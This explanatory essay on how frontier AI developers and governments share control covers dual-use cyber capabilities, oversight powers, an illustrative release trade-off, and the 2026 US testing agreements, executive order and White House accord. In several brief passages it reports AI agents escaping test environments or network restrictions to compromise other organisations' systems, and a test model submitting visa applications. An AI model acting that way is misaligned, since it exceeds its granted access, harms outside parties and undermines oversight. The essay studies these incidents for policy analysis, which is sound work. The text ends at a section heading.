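# How developers and governments can share control of a powerful, dangerous technology: the case of frontier AI

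## What is being governed, who takes part, and what the trade-off is

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability at the time. In 2026 a few private companies build the leading models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in the United States, and each decides largely for itself when a new model is safe enough to release. Governing frontier AI means settling how much say in that decision to give government agencies, auditors, legislators, judges, and the public, which could benefit from the technology or be harmed by it. Atomic energy, genetic engineering, aviation and cryptography all raised versions of this problem.

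### One capability, two uses

A technology is dual-use when the same knowledge or equipment serves both helpful and harmful ends. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), an economic theory paper, gives examples of shifts in both directions. Nuclear power grew out of military work and now generates electricity. Autonomous drones and facial recognition began as ideas for improving daily life and were later used in wars and by authoritarian governments.

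Software security is the clearest case in frontier AI. Some mistakes in programs, called vulnerabilities, let an outsider break in. A vulnerability that the software's makers don't yet know about is a zero-day, code that takes advantage of a vulnerability is an exploit, and the correction is a patch. Defenders and attackers both have to find a vulnerability before they can patch or exploit it, and the search is the same, so a model that is good at it helps whoever runs the model. Meserole (2026), who heads an industry body whose members are six large AI companies, called these capabilities "inherently dual-use" in *The AI Security Landscape*, testimony to the US Congress. Meserole said the likely victims are small operators in water, energy, health care and local government, which skilled attackers used to leave alone because they weren't worth the effort.

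The defenders' gains are already large. In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations early access to a model called Claude Mythos Preview to search their own software for flaws. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from May, the organisations found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in a month. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older model. Repair was much slower. Maintainers of open-source software (free code, often looked after by volunteers) had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them, and some asked the company to send reports more slowly.

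Most of these figures come from the developer and describe its own product. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) rejected the claim that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, thought there was "something fishy" about the data, and objected that outsiders had to take the company's word for the details. Anthropic's report explains the low patch count by saying that most of the flaws were still within the usual 90 days that finders allow before publishing, that its count probably missed some patches, and that the maintainers really are overloaded. The overload matters most for policy, because if finding flaws becomes easy and fixing them stays slow, many known flaws will remain open for a time, and others with a similar model can find them too.

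Attackers have begun to use that opening. *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026) described the first zero-day exploit that Google's analysts believe criminals developed with AI, a way round two-factor authentication in a popular administration tool. The criminals planned to use it on a mass scale, and Google thinks it may have stopped them by finding the flaw first. The analysts infer with high confidence that AI was involved because the code had textbook formatting and an invented severity score. In early November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) still saw no rise in exploitation to match the flood of newly discovered flaws (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later the agency reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. The attackers exploited old weaknesses,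 and their tools included software that security teams had originally built to test their own defences (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*).

In a harder case, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on 5 December 2026 that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. Such flaws can't be patched quickly. Organisations have to move to newer encryption standards based on different mathematics, and the two companies expect their own move to last into the first half of 2027. They told the US government, consulted it closely on what to disclose and when, and are keeping their methods secret. If they had published everything, defenders would have learned how urgent the move was, but attackers would also have learned where to look.

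Most disputes about sharing control are about misuse, meaning deliberate use of the technology to do harm, because the same capability produces both the benefit and the harm, and any rule that blocks one tends to block some of the other. The technology can also do harm without being misused. Between May and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing got around their network restrictions and compromised parts of another company's systems, with no human directing the individual steps.

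### Who can look, and who can stop

Many bodies can see or influence a developer's decisions, and each is a layer of oversight. The number of layers is a poor guide to how much control exists, because an on-site auditor has very different powers from a court that can issue an injunction. It helps to sort the layers by the strongest action each can take.

| Power | What it permits | Who can hold it over a frontier model |
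|---|---|---|
| To know | Seeing test results, incident reports or the model itself | The public (published reports only), auditors, testing agencies, security services |
| To advise | Recommending changes, publishing a warning | Auditors, testing agencies at home and abroad |
| To delay | Holding a release for a limited time | A testing agency, if the law makes its test compulsory; security services, by pressure; courts, by temporary order |
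| To stop | Halting training, release or use | The company's board; courts, after a case; legislatures, by statute; foreign governments, within their own borders |
| To own | Deciding what gets built, and for whom | Shareholders now; the state, if it took the company over |

The most important gap is between the power to advise and the power to stop. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) argues that control requires identifiable people who can detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and halt the action while halting still makes a difference. By that standard, the paper says, an outsider at most AI laboratories can ask, warn or publish, but can't stop anything. It compares this with bank supervision, where supervisors can start with a question, then issue a warning or an order, and finally freeze a product or withdraw a licence. Questions and warnings work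 because the bank knows the supervisor can take stronger action. But someone still has to use those stronger powers. Switzerland's financial regulator had worried about the bank Credit Suisse for years and had broad powers over it, but never used the strongest ones, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

Proposals that sound alike can sit at quite different points on this scale. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026) called for compulsory government testing of the most capable models before release. The US testing centre, a Commerce Department body then known as CAISI, would run the tests and recommend safeguards, but it could not approve or block a release. The developer would publish the findings, explain its response and make the final decision. If the centre missed its legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. Compulsory testing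 of this kind would let the government learn about a model, advise its developer and briefly delay its release.

Practice doesn't always follow the formal powers. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, an essay from mid-2026, recounts how the US government directed a temporary restriction on access to Anthropic's model Fable 5 because of a suspected way to bypass its safeguards. Amazon's cloud business, which supplies computing to AI developers, had reportedly raised the alarm. Anthropic disputed that the problem justified the restriction. According to the essay, cloud companies, intelligence agencies, the White House and the developer improvised a procedure, and nobody could say afterwards who had the authority to delay a release. The episode qualifies the claim that outsiders can't stop anything, since a government evidently can, at least for a while, but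 this one had no settled rule for when to do so.

### The trade-off in numbers

Suppose a developer has a new model ready and can release it to everyone, release it in stages, or withhold it altogether. The numbers here are invented and the units are arbitrary. Releasing the model to everyone would bring society a benefit of 100, but it would also carry a 1% chance of a catastrophe that does 20,000 in harm, which makes an expected harm of 200. Staged release means giving access first to a few vetted users and widening it as evidence of safety grows. Assume that this keeps 60% of the benefit and only 10% of the expected harm.

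The example has two decision-makers, a company and a government agency. The company earns 20% of the benefit as revenue and pays for 2% of the harm, because its legal liability and assets are limited. The agency gets credit for 10% of the benefit and takes the blame for all the harm.

| Choice | Benefit | Expected harm | Net for society | Net for the company | Net for the agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
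| Full release | 100 | 200 | −100 | 16 | −190 |
| Staged release | 60 | 20 | 40 | 11.6 | −14 |
| Withhold | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Society does best with staged release, but the company prefers full release (16 against 11.6) and the agency prefers to withhold (0 against −14). Each weighs only the part of the outcome that affects it, so they can reach these preferences without malice or incompetence.

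How far apart they are shows up better if the chance of catastrophe is allowed to vary. Call it *p*. For society, full release is worth 100 − 20,000*p* and staged release 60 − 2,000*p*. The two are equal when *p* is about 0.22%, and staged release stops being worthwhile at 3%. The same sums for the other two give this:

| Decider | Full release is best below | Staged release is best between | Withholding is best above |
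|---|---|---|---|
| Society | 0.22% | 0.22% and 3% | 3% |
| Company | 2.2% | 2.2% and 30% | 30% |
| Agency | 0.022% | 0.022% and 0.3% | 0.3% |

The company's thresholds are ten times society's, because its share of the benefit is ten times its share of the harm. The agency's thresholds are a tenth of society's, because its share of the harm is ten times its share of the benefit.

The table also suggests a remedy, changing each party's share of the harm or benefit. If the company had to pay for more than about 4.4% of the harm, it would choose staged release on its own, and above 60% it would withhold. The agency would choose staged release if it got credit for more than a third of the benefit. But changing the shares doesn't settle the value of *p*. If honest experts put it anywhere between 0.1% and 5%, any of the three choices might be right, and an apparent disagreement about values may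 really be about *p*.

### Why the deciders drift apart

Economists call this the principal–agent problem. One party (the agent) acts on behalf of another (the principal), knows more than the principal does, and wants something slightly different. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that frontier AI involves several layers of these relationships: society relies on governments, governments on laboratories, and boards on executives. *Robust Technology Regulation* notes that the scientists and companies best placed to learn about a technology's dangers often disagree with regulators about how far to develop it, which gives them little reason to report their beliefs truthfully.

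*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) presents a formal model of a technology whose potential for misuse society learns about over time. Under its assumptions, the best course is to adopt the technology slowly at first and then faster, but firms that don't bear all the social damage don't follow this course. Applying the same rule to every sector helps but generally doesn't fix the problem. The invented example leaves out this learning because it treats the choice as made only once.

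Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, separate two ways to learn. A developer can scale the technology up and see what happens, which risks irreversible harm, or it can wait, which postpones the gains. The developer in their model feels society's gains more strongly than society's losses, like the company in the example. They prove that the regulator gets the best worst-case result from an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far the technology may scale in each period, revised as information comes in. The regulator sets the cap at the pace it would choose itself, given what it knows. A developer with better information may still go slower, and that does society no harm, because if even an over-eager firm holds back, it has probably seen something worrying.

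The proof assumes, however, that the regulator wants what society wants, which isn't true of the agency in the example. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that people who face too much personal blame choose whatever decision is easiest to defend, such as a surgeon who refuses the sickest patients to keep his death rate down. A regulator who blocks a useful model is in a similar position, because the patients or software users who would have benefited mostly never find out.

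Regulators can also fail in the other direction, through regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) stresses that capture doesn't require bribery. An agency that doesn't understand the product asks the people who do, and most of them work for the companies. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a law article, cites earlier research finding that existing agencies lack the legal authority, expertise and resources to regulate new technologies comprehensively, which is one reason they turn to industry experts for guidance. Money can also compromise oversight. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned millions from the energy company Enron while approving its accounts, and both firms collapsed. In the example, a captured agency starts to weigh outcomes using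 the company's shares, so it finds full release acceptable.

Capture can also mean rules that large companies can afford to follow and small rivals can't. People disagree about how likely this is in AI. The private-governance paper argues that technology firms have seldom lobbied for such barriers in recent decades, and that a single central regulator would also face pressure from many other interest groups. OpenAI's blueprint is at least a partial exception to the first claim. In it, OpenAI asks Congress for a federal regime that would override state laws on the same risks, though it also says the rules shouldn't burden start-ups or lock in today's industry structure.

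The example leaves out that governments also have an interest in using the technology themselves. The Cairo Review cites reports that the US National Security Agency was using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks, and describes a dispute in which Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. A state that wants a capability for itself may restrict everyone else's access while continuing to pursue it.

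### Five positions, three questions of fact

People who accept all of this still disagree about who should hold which power. Five positions recur.

- **Voluntary cooperation.** Companies should share information and early access with government by agreement, as under the US executive order of 2 June 2026 (the June order) and the accord that six companies signed at the White House that September.
- **Binding public rules.** Legislatures should impose duties with penalties, and perhaps require official permission before release, because a promise binds only for as long as the company wants to keep it.
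- **Independent inspectors.** Private bodies with the necessary expertise should check developers against a standard, while government supervises the inspectors.
- **State direction or ownership.** A technology with this much military and economic weight should answer to the state directly, through contracts and orders or by public ownership.
- **Limits on the state.** The government is itself a possible misuser, so the law should restrict what it can demand from developers and do with their models.

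The positions overlap, and one person can hold several. For example, someone can want both binding rules for companies and firm limits on the security services. People who hold different positions often disagree about facts, and three factual questions account for most of that disagreement.

The first is whether companies keep their safety promises when doing so costs money or lets a rival get ahead. If they do, the 16 against 11.6 in the example overstates the problem, and voluntary cooperation may be enough. The second is whether a government body can judge a dangerous model well, and soon enough to matter. Someone has to estimate *p*, and an agency that gets it wrong by a factor of ten will make the wrong choice even with perfect motives. The third is how much benefit is lost through restriction compared with the misuse it prevents. The example's figures for staged release, which keeps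 60% of the benefit and 10% of the harm, are assumptions. If the true figures were 30% and 80%, because attackers soon got similar models elsewhere, staged release would be worse for society than withholding the model, and a developer that held back would mostly delay the defenders.

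## The case for voluntary cooperation

Supporters of voluntary cooperation want the developer to keep the release decision and give the government access by agreement. Officials test a model early and tell the company what they found, and the company decides what to do. This is US government policy in 2026. After President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House accord in September, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) quoted him as saying that the companies "understand that they have to self-police".

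Much of the argument rests on who understands the models. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump told reporters the models are so complex that it is "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models." The argument for cooperation is stronger if it starts from the fact that each side knows things the other doesn't, because complexity alone would be a reason to keep outsiders away altogether. The developer knows how it trained the model and where the model misbehaved in testing. The security services know which attacks foreign states are attempting and which systems' loss would harm the country most. To pool that knowledge, both sides have to be candid, and a company is more likely to show an embarrassing test result to a partner than to an agency that could fine it for the result.

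Supporters also say that rules age too fast. On the day of the accord, House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that advances in AI had "rendered obsolete" the principles and legislative ideas in a House task force's December 2024 report. Similarly, the European Commission proposed its AI Act in 2021, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. But Johnson also blamed an "elusive" consensus, which is a different problem. Congress never enacted the task force's ideas, so they are weak evidence of how well a law would have lasted. Legislators can also write a general duty into law and leave the technical detail to an agency.

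Voluntary cooperation is practical because it needs only a signed agreement, not a new law. Duball notes that Trump opposes federal AI legislation and Congress is deadlocked. The June order gave agencies 60 days to design a system for reviewing models before release, and they finished on the final day. But a president can undo what a predecessor set up by signature. The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that Trump revoked his predecessor's AI order in January 2025. The testing body created under that order survived, with a new name and brief.

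Supporters of the policy want different things from it. The administration treats it as a nearly complete answer. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, a fact sheet issued with the June order, says that government should "partner with innovators – not stifle them". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said after the September meeting that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the accord but called it only "a start", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta used the same words. At the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, called the accord "in many ways a positive step" but said it left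 other questions unanswered. OpenAI also signed, three months after asking Congress for compulsory testing. The signatures are therefore weak evidence that the industry thinks voluntary measures are enough.

### The testing agreements

The oldest current US arrangement is a set of agreements between AI developers and the US testing centre at NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. Anthropic and OpenAI made theirs in 2024. On 5 May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced three more, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports that a spokesperson confirmed the two older agreements continue on updated terms, which brings the number of participating developers to five.

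Under these agreements the centre examines models before public release and may continue afterwards. The developers frequently supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards. A publicly available model usually refuses requests such as helping to break into a power company's network, and a tester can't tell from the refusal whether the model is able to help. An attacker who tricks or steals the model may face no refusals, so testers want to see the most it can do. NIST doesn't list which safeguards are reduced or removed, but for tests of this kind they would have to include the ones that block dangerous requests about national-security subjects.

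Experts from other agencies can join the tests and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, which the centre convenes. The agreements also allow work in classified facilities, where evaluators can use secret information about real threats. By May the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on leading models that were still unreleased.

After testing, the centre tells the developer what it found, with the aim of "driving voluntary product improvements". It cannot require a fix or delay a release. On the scale from knowing to owning, the agreements let the government know and advise. They also give it access that would be hard to compel. A law can oblige a company to hand over a model, but good testing also depends on the company's engineers explaining how to get the best performance out of it.

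Three of the five developers signed while stricter oversight was under discussion. Axios noted that the announcement came a day after reports that the White House was considering "pre-clearance" of new models, meaning official approval before release. Nobody has shown that the reports influenced the companies, and such agreements take more than a day to negotiate. But the developers were choosing between cooperation and a possible mandate, rather than between cooperation and no oversight.

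### The June order

Four weeks later, the White House issued an order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that deals with one kind of danger, a model's ability to attack or defend computer systems. Suppose a developer has a new model that is unusually good at finding software flaws and wants to give it to a few outside organisations on 1 March 2027.

The developer first asks the government whether the model counts as a covered frontier model. Officials then run the model through a classified benchmark, in which both the tests and the threshold are secret. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, decides after consulting other officials. If the model falls below the threshold, the order has no further steps for the developer. If it meets the threshold, the developer can give the government access for up to 30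 days before the outside organisations get it, so from 30 January at the earliest. The order calls for confidentiality, security and intellectual-property protections during this period, but leaves the terms to be negotiated.

During this period the government and the developer also choose the trusted partners, the organisations that will receive the model before everyone else. The stated aim is to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. In the order, Trump also told the government's civilian cybersecurity agency to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to such tools. Skilled attackers used to ignore these small operators. The order also sets up a clearinghouse in which agencies and companies divide the work of scanning for flaws, confirm the ones they find and distribute patches. If it works, it would help with the backlog of unrepaired flaws that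 Anthropic's early-access programme ran into.

The 30 days cover only the period before release to trusted partners. The order sets no timetable for general release, so the public may wait much longer. The order also doesn't say what happens if the testers find something alarming. The government could argue, but the company would still decide what to do. An intelligence agency leads the procedure, while the civilian standards body is only consulted, which Ropes & Gray call a significant institutional choice.

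Before the signing, the main dispute was over the length of the window. BGR, a Washington lobbying firm, says Trump was due to sign an earlier version on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after Sacks raised concerns. That draft allowed up to 90 days of government access, and some industry officials had pushed for 14. In the example, a 90-day window would give the government access from 1 December, and a 14-day window only from 15 February. When rivals release new models every few months, a 90-day wait can use up most of a developer's lead. But a shorter window gives testers less time to learn how an unfamiliar model behaves.

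BGR found only one other notable change, which added the Commerce Secretary to the chain of consultation. Its managing director Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, thought that Sacks had delayed the document but lost the argument over it, since Trump signed practically the same text.

Section 3(c) of the order also says that officials may not read the section as authority to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. People often call this a ban on licensing, which goes a little too far, because Congress could still pass a licensing law, and a president could issue a different order if another statute gave the power to do so.

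### The White House accord

The order covers one capability and depends on each developer coming forward. The accord of 29 September 2026, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, is broader but shallower. Trump signed it with executives from six companies: Amodei, Zuckerberg, Google's chief executive Sundar Pichai, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Elon Musk for xAI, and Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which makes the chips that most AI developers use.

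The accord, quoted at length in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), commits each company to four layers of control. First, internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and use. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and should also ensure that models don't break into other systems. Second, an internal team checks that these controls work. Third, an independent external auditor or evaluator checks the same thing. Fourth, an independent committee of the company's board receives all the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

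*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) connects the clause about models breaking into systems to recent incidents that three of the signatories had disclosed. Anthropic, one of the three, had reported four cases in which its models left a test environment and got into other organisations' systems without permission.

The accord gave no dates. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that Trump put the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), in charge of following it up. On 3 December the task force and the six companies agreed on deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) listed them from a White House statement. The table matches these deadlines to the accord's four layers.

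| Layer in the accord | What each company agreed to do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Internal controls | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | 31 January 2027 |
| Internal checking team | Form the team | 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor | Hire one | 31 December 2026 |
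| Board committee | Aim to hold a meeting to review compliance | 31 January 2027 |

All five items concern setup, and a company can meet them all without an auditor having finished any work because, as Stan points out, there is no deadline for the audits. The board item is weaker still, since the company need only "aim" to hold the meeting. The December hiring date gives a company four weeks to find a firm able to audit a frontier model, which favours firms that are already available. The section after next discusses who should choose and pay these auditors.

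Microsoft, Amazon and all Chinese and European developers didn't sign the accord. Microsoft does have a testing agreement, but Amazon, whose cloud business reportedly warned about Anthropic's Fable 5, didn't sign one. Meta and Nvidia signed the accord but weren't among the five developers with testing agreements in May.

The accord also has no penalty for breaking it. Trump called it "morally binding", Duball reported that no one had announced an enforcement mechanism, and in December Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) still quoted a description of it as "nonbinding". When Trump talked about catching those who misuse models, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA. These agencies pursue crimes and foreign threats, which don't include a company's failure to hire an auditor.

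Ordinary law still applies. People harmed by a model can sue, and OpenAI already faces a class action over the incident in which its agents got into another company's systems. The FTC can also treat a broken public promise as deception of consumers, as it has done when companies ignored their own privacy policies. Trump left the FTC off his list of enforcers, as Duball noted, but five days later he made its chairman one of the task force's leaders. It is unclear whether the commission would bring such a case against a signatory, and a vaguer promise would make the case harder to prove.

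Critics thought the accord did far too little. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, objected to putting "so much faith in self-policing" after the summer's incidents. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society, argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risk. Jia's colleague Shri Narayanan was more favorable and saw the accord as an attempt to leave room for innovation in both safety and capability. Rugaber and colleagues observed that the companies were already doing some of what they promised, or had promised it before. The accord therefore adds value mostly through its external auditors and board committees, and because all six companies made the same commitments on the same day.

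### What sharing information can change

Cooperation can change the company's decision in the invented example from the previous section, where full release is worth 16 to the company and staged release 11.6. Suppose government testers use classified knowledge to convince the company that the chance of catastrophe is 3%, not 1%. Full release is then worth 8 to the company and staged release 10.8, so it switches to staged release without anyone ordering it to.

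If the testers raise the company's estimate only from 1% to 1.5%, the company still prefers full release, by 14 to 11.4, although society would lose 200. When the estimate is between society's threshold of 0.22% and the company's threshold of 2.2%, the company may make the wrong choice for everyone else even if it knows everything the government knows.

In that range, restraint depends on a promise, which holds only if the company would lose more than it gains by breaking it. At 1%, the company gains 4.4 by releasing fully. Its losses from departing customers, government contracts or staff would have to exceed that amount, which is more than a fifth of the 20 it would earn from a full release. Supporters think the losses can be that large. Huang said at the White House that "safety is how trust is earned", and a company that sells to banks and hospitals does have a lot of trust to lose. A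 later section examines the companies' record to see whether the threat of losing that trust has been enough in practice.

A promise can also be easier to keep if rivals make it too. Developers rush partly because a competitor might finish first, and if all the main competitors wait the same 30 days, none falls far behind. The accord includes regular meetings at which the companies are to update their standards together. The benefit of acting together shrinks with every serious developer that stays outside the accord.

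### The Paris Call

The gaps matter more across borders, because a US arrangement reaches foreign developers only if they choose to join. The nearest international counterpart is the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, signed on 9 November 2026 by ten companies and six countries, including France and Canada. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and pledged to share alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines or common limits on risk, The Next Web reported that month in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*.

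OpenAI and Anthropic signed both the Paris Call and the White House accord. Microsoft signed only the Paris Call, while Google and Meta signed only the White House accord. The governments of the United States and China, home to most of the leading developers, did not sign the Paris Call. Its most useful part may be the shared alerts, since a country can't ask for help with an incident it hasn't heard about. But a promise to share alerts is of little use when the governments making it have few frontier developers to report on.

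### The precedent of recombinant DNA

The best historical evidence that voluntary restraint can work comes from biology. In the early 1970s, scientists learned to join DNA from different organisms and grow the result in bacteria. The technique, called recombinant DNA, promised new medicines. It also worried some of its inventors, because the usual host, *E. coli*, lives in the human gut, and nobody could rule out that an altered strain would escape and spread disease.

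In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or new toxins, and inserting DNA from viruses that infect animals, including some that cause cancer. The signatories had no authority over anyone, but as far as historians know, researchers kept to the moratorium, even though it delayed work that could have made careers.

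About 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide what should replace it. They agreed that precautions should increase with the risk. Low-risk experiments could go ahead in an ordinary laboratory, riskier ones needed sealed rooms and weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside, and the most dangerous would wait. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which pays for much of US biomedical research, turned this approach into detailed guidelines.

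The guidelines bound scientists who worked with NIH money. Drug companies spending their own money could ignore them, but the main companies followed them anyway. Eli Lilly, which was preparing to make human insulin in engineered bacteria, asked the NIH's committee for permission to exceed the guidelines' ten-litre limit on cultures. In 1980 the NIH added a formal procedure for companies that wanted to comply voluntarily, with protection for their trade secrets. Years of work produced no known case of illness from a recombinant organism, so the NIH relaxed its rules from 1978 onward, and engineered insulin reached American patients in the early 1980s. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, much the same path, slow at first and then faster, is best for a technology with uncertain dangers.

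Supporters of voluntary cooperation find this history encouraging because the experts saw the problem first, acted within months and wrote rules that they could revise. But they were helped by several conditions that AI developers lack. Most of the scientists in 1974 worked at universities and depended on public grants, so the NIH could punish a breach by cutting off their money. Companies had reason to fear stricter rules if they misbehaved, because Congress considered more than a dozen bills on the subject in the late 1970s, and the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, passed its own binding ordinance in 1977. Eli Lilly also needed the drug regulator's approval to sell insulin, so it would have been foolish to antagonise another health agency while applying.

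Timing mattered too. In 1974 nobody was selling a product made with recombinant DNA, so a pause of some eight months sacrificed scientific priority but almost no revenue. In a 2008 essay for *Nature*, Berg argued that scientists at public institutions should settle such questions with the public early, before corporate research comes to dominate the field. Corporate research already dominates frontier AI. The danger of recombinant DNA also turned out to be smaller than feared, so the NIH never had to ask companies to give up something valuable for good. The precedent supports voluntary rules backed by money and a credible threat of law much more than it supports promises alone.

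### Is it licensing by another name?

Some critics of the June order think it asks for too little, and others think it will end up compulsory. Conner (2026) put the second view in the headline of *The Many Open Questions*, calling the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. Cooksey reported the same fear among technology companies, and Ropes & Gray explain how it could come true. Once most large developers take part, careful companies are expected to do the same. A developer that stays out then faces awkward questions from customers and investors, and perhaps from a court deciding whether it was negligent.

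The administration's reply is section 3(c), which is a good answer on the law. Under a licensing system, releasing a product without permission is illegal. Under the June order, a developer breaks no rule by never contacting the NSA, and one that does contact the agency can still release its model whatever the tests show.

The way the scheme has worked in practice gives critics more evidence that it isn't fully voluntary. Companies bargained hard over whether the window would be 90, 30 or 14 days, even though none of them has to accept one. This was partly because those planning to take part wanted good terms, but it also suggests that they didn't expect refusing to be easy. The temporary restriction on Fable 5 showed that the government can hold back a model without any licensing law. The task force then took a tone that is hard to reconcile with a voluntary scheme. *Trump AI directive sparks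 questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that its first "action" came within two weeks of the accord, after a test model from Anthropic had submitted visa applications. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force told developers to disclose incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

All of this is informal pressure rather than licensing, because developers don't have to wait for approval. A company that is refused a licence can demand reasons and go to court, but one that gives in to a phone call from the government has no formal decision to appeal. Both groups of critics may therefore be right. The scheme can burden developers and still give the public no reliable protection, because the pressure depends on who is in office and how they feel about the company.

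### The secret text, and who has read it

The agencies finished the framework on 1 August 2026, and the White House then showed it to selected technology companies. CBS News reported on 10 September that it had still not been published, and Conner found the same in mid-October. More than 25 organisations from the left and the right asked for its release in a letter led by two advocacy groups, Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology.

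The order classifies the tests and the threshold, and there is a sound reason to keep them secret. A published benchmark would show attackers which abilities the NSA worries about most, and a developer could tune a model to score just under the threshold. But the order does not require the framework to be classified, and attackers would learn little from it because it deals with procedure: how a developer applies, what protections its model gets, and how partners are chosen.

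Secrecy about the procedure causes problems. Conner lists basic questions that remained open, including which models the framework covers and whether a developer that joins may still share its model with foreign governments. The last question matters to Britain, whose AI Security Institute also tests frontier models. Ropes & Gray add that the public has had no chance to comment on the standard, although federal agencies usually allow comment when they set one. Secrecy also weakens the policy, because a voluntary scheme relies on reputation to keep companies honest, and outsiders can't hold a company to terms they haven't seen.

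The large companies that saw the draft may also gain from this. In *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, Stan (2026) describes how the White House largely left smaller and open-source developers out of the preview, so they have to plan around rules they can't read. One reply is that only a few companies build models strong enough to pass the threshold, and officials consulted the ones the framework would affect. The administration also states in its fact sheet that it is "not in the business of picking winners and losers". The big companies that take part also give up weeks of lead time and expose trade secrets to government staff.

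That answer is reasonable for a small firm that is years from the frontier. It works less well for a firm close to the frontier, which needs to know before training a model whether to plan for a month's delay. It fails for open-weight developers, who publish their models for anyone to download. They can let the NSA examine a model first, but once they publish it they can't limit access to trusted partners, so a scheme built around staged release suits companies that keep their models on their own servers.

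Choosing trusted partners also gives some customers an advantage over others. A security company that gets a powerful flaw-finding model two months before its competitors can sell a better service during that time, and Ropes & Gray warn of a tiered system in which favoured companies get the best models first. This objection is much weaker if the early places go to rural hospitals and local utilities, as the order's aims suggest, than if they go to large technology firms and banks. Publishing the procedure and criteria for choosing partners would let people check which is happening, without revealing anything about the benchmark.

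## The case for binding public rules

Supporters of binding rules argue that only a law can give the public the power to stop a developer, and that only a law holds every developer to the same terms. Brian Schatz, a Democratic senator from Hawaii, made the first argument on the Senate floor on the day of the White House accord. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reported that he asked whether anyone trusted companies "rolling toward the biggest IPOs in human history" (their first sales of shares to the public) to regulate themselves instead of maximising profit. Some Republicans agree, including Josh Hawley of Missouri, who called the same day for compulsory testing of models before release. Trump and the six companies also granted in the accord that turning its steps into law over time might make sense.

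The argument that binding rules put developers on equal terms grew out of experience with the voluntary scheme. In August 2026 Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat and vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote to the administration with four colleagues. They objected to unpredictable oversight and opaque standards, after what his office called haphazard responses to models from Anthropic and OpenAI (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). Under a published rule, both companies would have known beforehand what to expect. Such a rule would also stop a careless developer from saving money by skipping precautions that a careful rival pays for. The California Legislature used a version of this argument in *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), finding that the major developers already published safety policies voluntarily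 but that not all of them gave consistent and sufficient information.

Legislators can require developers to disclose what they know, get permission first, or pay for harm afterwards. These tools differ greatly in strength. Governments can also agree by treaty to accept inspections.

### Disclosure duties in California and New York

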